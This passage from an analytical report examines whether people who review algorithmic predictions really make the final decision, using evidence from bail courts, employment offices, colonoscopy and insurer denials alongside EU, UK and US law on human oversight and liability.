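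This explanation fits the results, but others could too. Judges might also have treated the recommendation as a default, or as a sign of what the state now expected of them. Whatever the reason, judges decided differently when a recommendation was added to information they already had, which supports the designers of guidance on an important point.

A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration overall, partly because judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. A recommendation can therefore sway marginal cases without deciding most of them.

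Elections provide another test of whether fear of blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. The judges were evidently responding to public scrutiny, since the algorithm's advice was no more persuasive before the vote than after it. But detention is the safer choice for a judge even without an algorithm, because voters cannot learn whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. The result is therefore good evidence that fear of blame affects decisions, but weaker evidence that the algorithm's backing does.

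Judges who override a recommendation do not necessarily make better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges resembled the third officer in the table more than the second, but they were still causally responsible for the outcomes.

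### Employment offices in Switzerland and Sweden

A prediction can influence people even if it comes with no recommendation. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, an algorithm predicted how long each new job seeker would remain unemployed, so that caseworkers could give more help to those at risk of long unemployment. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses data from 2013 and 2014 on 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of the job seekers.

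This experiment has no override rate because it gave caseworkers no recommendation to accept or reject. The same is true of a guidance-based design. Researchers can still measure the prediction's effect by randomising whether caseworkers see it and comparing what they do with and without it.

The caseworkers did the opposite of what the canton intended. When they saw that a job seeker was predicted to be unemployed only briefly, they became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and these job seekers found work sooner. They did not become more likely to do so for people predicted to be unemployed for a long time. Without the predictions, caseworkers had not favoured the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so a simple preference for easy cases does not explain the change.

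Arni and Körtner think that the caseworkers were avoiding blame. If the algorithm predicts that someone will find work in two months and they are still unemployed after four, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. If it predicted ten months, nobody will be surprised. An optimistic prediction therefore exposes the caseworker to blame, whereas a recommendation of the kind the Kentucky judges received protects the decision maker from it. Arni and Körtner infer this motive from a model and from the pattern of meetings, and did not observe supervisors blaming anyone.

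The predictions were also very poor. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own expectations, yet they still changed whom the caseworkers helped. A written description could similarly influence a doctor who learns little from it but knows that the hospital may later compare her diagnosis with it.

Swedish caseworkers had more explicit rules about when they could depart from an algorithm. Sweden's employment service used an algorithm to recommend whether a job seeker should search alone or join a support programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Caseworkers had to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job search assistance, and they needed a committee's approval to offer it when the algorithm had recommended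 something else. The 3,161 reasons they recorded don't give an overall override rate, because other departures required no explanation.

Rambjer measured the quality of caseworkers' decisions by the employment rate among people they had left to search for work alone. If caseworkers are good at identifying who needs help, most of these people should find work. Their employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been under the algorithm, and only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers who departed from the algorithm more often also had lower employment among their job seekers overall.

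The algorithm classified only 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification, and the service replaced it with an updated version in April 2023. Rambjer doubts that the caseworkers just made bad predictions. When they rejected a programme because they thought someone had a high chance of finding work, they were right more often than chance would explain. In other cases they may have been pursuing different goals. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more native-born people to programmes. This lowered employment among native-born people and did not change it among immigrants.

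Caseworkers who override an algorithm may be deciding what a programme is for, as well as who needs it. That is a bigger decision than checking a prediction, and it makes them answerable for more. An agency would miss this if it counted every override as an error, but it would be equally wrong to assume that every override reflects a considered view of the programme's purpose.

### Whether people can still decide unaided

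The Allegheny screeners could catch the tool's mistakes partly because they had done the job without it. People who have always worked with an algorithm may never acquire that ability, and people who had it may lose it. They would still have the right to overrule the algorithm, but would be less able to use that right well.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians. In 2025, Budzyń and others reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared the adenoma detection rate for colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with the rate for those performed without it in the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that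 can become cancer.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If AI caused it, the doctors missed growths in some patients that they would previously have found.

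But the study could not establish the cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that detection may have changed because of the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients. Patients examined without AI after its introduction might, for instance, have had fewer growths to find. The statistical uncertainty may also be greater than the published range for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points, suggests. That range is almost exactly what one gets by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, but 19 doctors performed them, so a change in a few doctors' habits would affect many examinations at once.

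By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. The two findings could also both be true, because a beginner may learn from a program what a growth looks like, while an experienced doctor may search less carefully once a program is searching too.

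Doctors may not always have a program that more than makes up for any loss of unaided skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* points out that studies of routine practice have questioned the gains found in randomised trials. Even if the program were excellent, the loss would matter for responsibility, because a hospital that relies on a doctor to notice what the program misses needs her to be able to find it herself. The hospital can know whether she can only by testing her occasionally without the program.

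### How clinicians describe their own final call

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 people in the United States who use AI at work, including two radiologists and four other physicians. The clinicians said they kept both the authority to decide and accountability for the result. "We make the final call," one radiologist said, describing the AI as still in the background.

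Some people outside medicine also had formal authority to decide but described it differently. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Bank staff had even less authority, because an automated system approved or refused loans. They had to explain refusals to customers without knowing the reasons.

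Lee and colleagues distinguish the clinicians from the recruiting director by what their workplaces expect. The clinicians were expected to evaluate and override the AI as an ordinary part of their work, whereas the director needed a strong reason to depart from its advice. The Polish caseworkers were closer to the director, because they had to justify a decision only when they departed from the algorithm. A hospital could put its doctors in a similar position without changing the software by asking them to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the program. Asking for a brief reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that imbalance, though it would take more of their time.

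The interviews show how six clinicians see their role. They don't measure how much the AI influences them, and the crossover trial suggests that clinicians can be poor judges of that. The radiologist who said that humans make the final call would like the program that looks for bleeds to help him make it by warning him when a scan is of poor quality or differs from the scans it was trained on.

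## What laws and courts count as a human decision

Clinicians say that they make the final call, and whether they do has legal consequences. Some laws require a person to decide, and others exempt software from regulation because a person decides after seeing its output. Data protection law lets a court treat the software's output as the decision even when a person made the final call. Liability law determines who compensates a patient when the decision was wrong. The same doctor can count as the decision maker for one of these purposes and not for another.

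### Laws that require a human decision

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop systems the Act classes as "high-risk" to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each one to the program that describes chest X-rays.

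| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What a doctor would need |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Figures on how often the text omits each finding |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Training on errors of omission as well as commission |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | To know whether silence about a shadow means "absent" or "not assessed" |
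| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Access to the scan, and freedom to enter findings the program left out |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | A way to switch the program off and read scans without it |

Article 14 still applies to a program that gives information but no recommendation. Its clause on automation bias singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations" for people's decisions, so the drafters expected people to over-rely on information too. A system like ConfGuide would have difficulty meeting clause 4(d), because the doctor cannot restore a finding that the filter has removed. A hospital would have the same difficulty if it gave the ward doctor a description without the image, because she could not usefully disregard the description.

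The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because the developer only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and the clinicians in the crossover trial did not believe that AI had misled them. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A developer could supply the figures, the training and the stop button, and doctors could still miss most of the shadows that the text left out. A regulator could object that such oversight is not effective, but would need a measure of effectiveness, which the article does not provide. Green's proposal would fill that gap by requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system.

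Article 14 generally requires only that a person be able to check the system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, it also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law treats this rule as disproportionate.

Under Article 26, hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not mention time. A hospital that gives a doctor forty scans to read in an hour is hardly supporting her, but a regulator or court would have to interpret "support" to include enough time.

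Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record enough, they could help investigators find out why a text left out a shadow. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot warns that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt or settings that produced a particular result. The organisation legally required to explain a decision may therefore lack the evidence to do so.

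None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that a 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date applies to a program that describes X-rays, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for diagnostic decisions and normally requires an outside body to assess it. A hospital that buys such a program today cannot rely on Article 14 for nearly two years.

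California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the person must do. It applies when a health insurer uses AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. That person must review the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

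Under this law, an insurer could give its physicians written guidance, but they would still have to consider the file. A physician who read only a program's summary would probably fall short, because the law specifies the material she must consider. This requirement is a better safeguard than a right to override alone. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a record that a physician opened a file does not show that she considered its contents.

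### Exemptions for software that leaves the decision to a person

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing disease as a medical device, which can mean reviewing it before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

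1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sources such as laboratory tests and heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

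The last two criteria give developers who want to avoid device regulation a reason to offer options and explain them instead of giving a single answer. A list of possible diagnoses or treatments meets the third criterion, even in order of priority, but a specific diagnosis or directive does not. For the fourth, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and methods behind the software, its validation results, and any unknown or missing patient information.

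The 2026 guidance weakens that incentive. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the guidance is software that proposes a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists the greater tolerance of single recommendations among the main changes since 2022. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation.

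Any program that analyses an X-ray image fails the first criterion, whether it writes "pneumonia" or "increased opacity in the lower right lung". In one of the FDA's examples, a program turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnosis, and the FDA will not oversee it. If the same program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device that the FDA will oversee.

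ConfGuide would therefore fail immediately if a company sold it in the United States. MedGellan would get further because it reads a triage note and the radiologist's written report, which both count as medical information. Its "high likelihood of X" might pass as an entry in a list of options. But a doctor who received only its guidance, as the simulated physician did, could not review the basis for that guidance. The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it, and the patients had come through an emergency department.

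That reason applies equally to the doctor with forty scans waiting. But the exclusion depends on the task the developer designed the software for, not on how busy its users are. A program for routine scans could therefore meet the criterion and still be used in a hospital where nobody has time to review its output. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) adds that the agency has still not explained when a decision is "time critical".

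The AI Act has its own exemption, for systems in the listed areas such as employment and credit. Under Article 6(3), on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies if the system meets any of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
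- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A developer of guidance could claim the exemption under the fourth condition by saying that its program prepares the material and a person makes the assessment, but the stronger the evidence that the guidance works, the weaker that claim is. Under the Act's preamble, a system does not materially influence a decision if it does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of the decision. The preamble's examples of preparatory work are tasks like indexing files and translating documents. Guidance is meant to improve people's decisions, and it cannot do that without affecting their substance.

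A system in the listed areas is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. This rule covers many guidance systems. A program that wrote arguments for and against hiring each applicant would be profiling them, even if it never recommended anyone, and so would a tool like the one in the Polish job centres.

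Article 6(3) does not apply to medical devices, because it is an exception only to the rule for the listed areas. A program that describes X-rays therefore qualifies for neither the American exemption nor the European one. Withholding the diagnosis earns no exemption in the field where Banerjee and his co-authors have mostly tested guidance.

### What a label can buy

A critic can say that developers get these exemptions by describing their software in the right way. Both exemptions depend heavily on what the developer intends the software to do, and the main evidence of that intent is the developer's own writing. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review advises companies that want to stay outside device regulation to invest "above all" in labelling and interface transparency that support independent judgment.

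This advice is sensible, and some of what it produces is useful, such as a label stating how often a program misses each finding, which the ward doctor lacked. But the American exemption depends on whether the software is meant to allow independent review, not on whether doctors carry out that review. A company could publish an excellent account of its methods that no doctor reads. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, and the statute lets the government withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. These measures only partly address the problem, because neither routinely checks how doctors use the product.

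European regulators have tried harder to stop developers from relying on labels. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes their statement that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Under the draft, adding a person who approves each output does not make a hiring program low-risk. DLA Piper (2026) warns that a company also cannot sell a general-purpose system for recruitment and public decision making while excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The draft considers a system's instructions, advertising and technical documents together.

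Lawyers give different weight to human involvement. Freshfields reads the draft guidelines as allowing a developer to cite it as evidence that its system does only preparatory work. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* stresses how the system is used in practice, particularly where decision makers systematically rely on its output. These readings are compatible in principle but hard to apply together, because the developer must assess and document its claim to the exemption before it sells the system, when it can't yet see how much customers will rely on it. An experiment that varied the text shown to test users could provide better evidence before the sale. The guidelines are still a draft, according to the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, so the final version could settle some of this.

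### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of the narrow reading that would let a company avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision.

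A German bank refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay. When OQ asked what her score was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions. Designers of programs that give guidance say essentially the same thing about their programs.

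In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU applied three conditions for an automated decision. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. The second condition was met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The third was a significant effect on the person, and the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that calculates it is already making an automated decision.

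The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the scoring either, because it generally did not have the information. A patient is in the same position when the doctor cannot say why the program left out the shadow.

An organisation may make such automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person affected explicitly consents. That person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

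The judgment's reach is less clear. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it covers cases where humans took part but almost always followed the score. This seems right, since a bank employee cannot later change how SCHUFA made the score. But the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and did not examine how any employee reached a decision. A lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence could therefore argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

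### Applying SCHUFA to written guidance

Suppose an outside company writes descriptions of scans for a hospital, and a doctor sends a patient home after the description omits a shadow. The patient could argue that the description was the decision and the doctor's signature a formality. The company would reply that a description is not a score and that it recommended nothing, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because the CJEU asked what effect the score had on the loan. If doctors almost always send patients home when the description mentions no shadow, the description can determine the outcome just as a score can.

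The patient would have more difficulty proving that doctors draw strongly on the text. Evidence like the banks' refusals after low scores would not be enough, because doctors can agree with the text without relying on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show pneumonia, and the text mentions a shadow in 45 of those and in none of the others. That leaves 955 scans with no shadow mentioned, of which 950 are clear. A perfect doctor who never read the text would still sign "no pneumonia" on more than 99 per cent of those 955. To show reliance, the patient would need to know what doctors did with the five pneumonia scans where the text mentioned no shadow, or how their diagnoses changed when the text did.

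It also follows that the same program could be making decisions in one department and not in another. The description plays the determining role where hurried doctors sign whatever the text implies, but not where they study every scan. The supplier's legal position would then depend on working conditions it does not control, so it has a reason to find out about them.

The argument changes if the hospital runs the program itself, because the CJEU's worry about a gap arose from a case with three parties, in which the one with the information was not the one that refused the loan. A hospital that both produces the text and signs the diagnosis has to answer for both, so the main question is whether the doctor had a real part in the decision. Guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities have long required human oversight to be more than a token gesture, and to come from someone with the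 authority and competence to change the result.

ConfGuide's filter is an easier case because nobody reviews the findings it marks as absent, so a court would have no human judgment to examine in that part of the result. Because the decision would use health data, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

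The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, the extent to which profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

Parliament also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so the test still matters for hospitals.

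A doctor who glances at the screen and signs would probably fail the test, and the colleague who studies each scan would pass. The ward doctor is a harder case because she reasons carefully but relies entirely on the program's description. If describing a patient's lung counts as profiling, which is plausible because the definition includes evaluating someone's health, the statute gives a court a reason to count that reliance against her. The SCHUFA reasoning would lead to the same conclusion more directly, because it starts with how much weight the machine's output carries, not how well the person reasons.

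The word "meaningful" will need a good deal of interpretation, and the test does not set a minimum time or level of access. Still, it has an advantage over laws that only require a person to have the power to override, because a hospital cannot meet it just by providing an override button that nobody uses.

### Negligence and the standard of care

These rules determine whether a person counts as having decided, but not who pays for a bad decision. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough to make a doctor liable for negligence. The patient must usually show that the doctor owed him a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused his injury.

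English law has held since *Bolam* (1957) that a doctor is not negligent if she acted in a way that a responsible body of doctors in her field would accept as proper. In *Bolitho*, 40 years later, the House of Lords added that this professional opinion must withstand logical analysis. If competent radiologists often miss shadows as faint as the one a doctor missed, she may not be liable, even though she made the final decision. Negligence law therefore does not make someone liable merely for making the final decision, but she still bears the risk of a claim because she is easier to sue than the developer.

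Asking for advice can sometimes satisfy the standard of care. In *Wilsher*, a 1986 Court of Appeal case, a junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. He asked a senior colleague to check, and the colleague missed the mistake. The judges held that the junior had met his duty by asking, and that the senior had been negligent. A doctor who relied on a program might hope to be judged the same way. If a court accepted that the reliance was reasonable, the patient would have to claim against the hospital that chose the program or the company that built it, because a program, unlike the senior colleague, owes the patient no duty of care.

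The standard will also change as doctors' habits do. Once most radiologists use a program, a doctor who ignores it may have to explain why, and one who follows it will find experts to defend her. The mock jurors who punished radiologists for contradicting a correct AI suggest how that argument might go. With written guidance, the argument could favor either side, because two competent doctors can read the same description and draw different conclusions.

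### Product liability and the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. But the preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then acted on it. The Commission reasoned that the harm could then be traced to a human act, so proving causation would be no harder than without AI.

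That is the designers' claim in legal form, and the ward doctor's case shows what is wrong with it. It is easy to establish that she sent the patient home, but a claim against the developer would depend on why the text left out the shadow, which is hard to establish. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it later did. National law still governs negligence claims over AI advice.

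The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a program that a hospital bought before then falls under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Instructions and warnings count, but the preamble adds that a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. A supplier could not escape liability for dangerous omissions just by telling doctors to check every scan, so the label that helps a developer obtain an exemption in the United States would be much less useful here.

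The directive also eases the problem of proof that Lawton and colleagues described. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, as long as the patient shows this is likely.

A developer of guidance might argue, more easily than the maker of a diagnostic program could, that a description of a lung is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the CJEU held that a newspaper was not made defective by printing harmful health advice, which was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A court should probably reject the developer's argument. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is a defective product,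 although it only provides a number, and software that fails to detect a shadow is faulty in the same way.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and their versions will differ. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but states may remove that defence under certain conditions. A patient harmed by a defect that nobody could have found might therefore receive compensation in one country but not another.

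The manufacturer of a defective program is liable to the patient for the full harm even if the doctor was also careless, because Article 13 of the directive rules out any reduction based on a third party's act or omission. The patient can recover the whole sum from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or the hospital under national law. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, argue for joint accountability in AI-assisted care, partly to avoid scapegoating, and the directive comes close to providing it where compensation is concerned.

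## Case reports from insurance, driving and military targeting

Working conditions often determine whether a final decision is really a person's own, and outsiders learn about those conditions only from lawsuits, official investigations or journalism. These sources can show what the person deciding could see, what pressure they faced and who answered for the harm. Because they concentrate on cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often people decide well.

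### The estimate for Frances Walter

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on day 17 her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying for her care. According to medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported the case in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

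Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the public insurance for older Americans. Her insurer had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. naviHealth's staff enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into a program called nH Predict. It finds similar people among 6 million past patients and estimates how long the new patient will need to stay. The company says that nH Predict is "used as a guide" to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that it does not determine coverage.

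By that account, nH Predict is a guidance-based design, because it predicts a patient's recovery and a physician decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. But an estimated length of stay is very close to a decision about when to end payment. An insurer can turn "16.6 days" into an end date without thinking further about the patient. The hotline participants who saw "risk of violence" still had to decide whether to call the police, and many disregarded the flag.

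The timing of Walter's denial may reflect scheduling rather than deference to the estimate. Staff also use the estimate to schedule their reviews, and a physician who reviews a patient around day 17 can only refuse further payment around day 17, however independently she judges the case. The physician's own reasoning is better evidence that the estimate influenced the decision. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage.

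A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. The ruling took more than a year, and while she fought the denial, Walter had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The judge held the insurer responsible for the decision, but STAT reports no consequence for the medical director who had cited the estimate.

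### Who set the targets at UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in May 2020, so it had no part in Walter's denial. Former employees told STAT that its managers then turned the estimates into targets. Several had found nH Predict useful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how the company applied it.

The company's care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, collect records, run the algorithm and talk to families. They can approve further care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator is unsure whether a patient qualifies, a physician called a medical director makes the final decision. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) puts the current staff at about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. It maintains that the directors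 judge each patient individually, "without relying on nH Predict".

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, the company gave coordinators a target in 2022 of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's estimates, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target covered a coordinator's patients as a group. If ten patients had estimates of 17 days each, under the 2023 target their stays had to total less than 171.7 days, so one patient who needed an extra week would put the coordinator over the limit unless others left early.

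Such a target is too narrow to distinguish good judgment from luck. Suppose the estimates are right on average, at 17 days, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of seven days. The average for 300 patients would vary by about 2.4 per cent by chance alone. A coordinator who judged all 300 correctly would still overshoot the 1 per cent margin about a third of the time.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives staff incentives to use it that way. A spokesperson said the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. That reply is consistent with the documents, but a coordinator can reduce her patients' total days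 only by reducing the days of individual patients.

The target applied to the coordinators, while the physicians made the final decisions. The target could still affect the outcome, because coordinators decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. A coordinator who feared for her job might not ask for an extension that a physician would have granted. The physician could judge every file honestly without ever learning that the target had influenced its contents. Calling the physician the decision maker is correct, but it directs attention away from the managers who set the target.

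Coordinators also had little time. One had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. STAT does not report how long physicians spent on each case. In 2021, coordinators complained that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. In response to complaints about one physician who kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor said the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

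If the supervisor was right, the clinician who knew least about the patient made the final decision. The coordinators had written that these patients were not ready to leave, so the company already had a human judgment that differed from the algorithm's date. Human review failed because another person overruled the coordinator, apparently without reading her reasons.

The company also gave coordinators a script for nursing homes that resisted a discharge. They were to explain that the projections compared the patient with similar ones around the country, and then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the script was meant to draw out evidence. The estimate is an average, so many patients who are typical of their group will need longer, though it is fair to ask whether a patient differs from the others. The nursing home had to show why the machine's number should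 not apply, much as the recruiting director had to defend any departure from the AI's recommendation.

### What successful appeals can prove

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 per cent of these denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" often quoted online comes from this allegation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

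The 90 per cent figure is the share of appeals that patients won, not the algorithm's error rate. If that figure and the 0.2 per cent appeal rate are both right, then out of 1,000 denied patients, two appeal and roughly 1.8 win. Nobody has tested the other 998 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90 per cent. It could also be high, because very sick patients may be unable to appeal.

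The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. This reflects more on the physicians than on the algorithm, because under the company's rules a physician had made every one of those denials. New medical records may explain some reversals. Even so, a first review offers patients little protection when its denials are almost always reversed on appeal.

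An outside reviewer does not always help either. In 2020 nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She lost two appeals, the second decided by a reviewer independent of the insurer. A judge then found that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and said it should pay for her treatment in full. Her bill had reached almost $40,000. The outside reviewer had no length-of-stay target to meet, so pressure to follow an algorithm does not explain every mistaken decision that matches its estimate.

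Denial rates before and after the algorithm's introduction are also hard to interpret. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The insurer got a new algorithm and new reviewers at the same time, so the increase alone cannot show which was responsible.

### The Lokken lawsuit

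Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for most of a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, on behalf of everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

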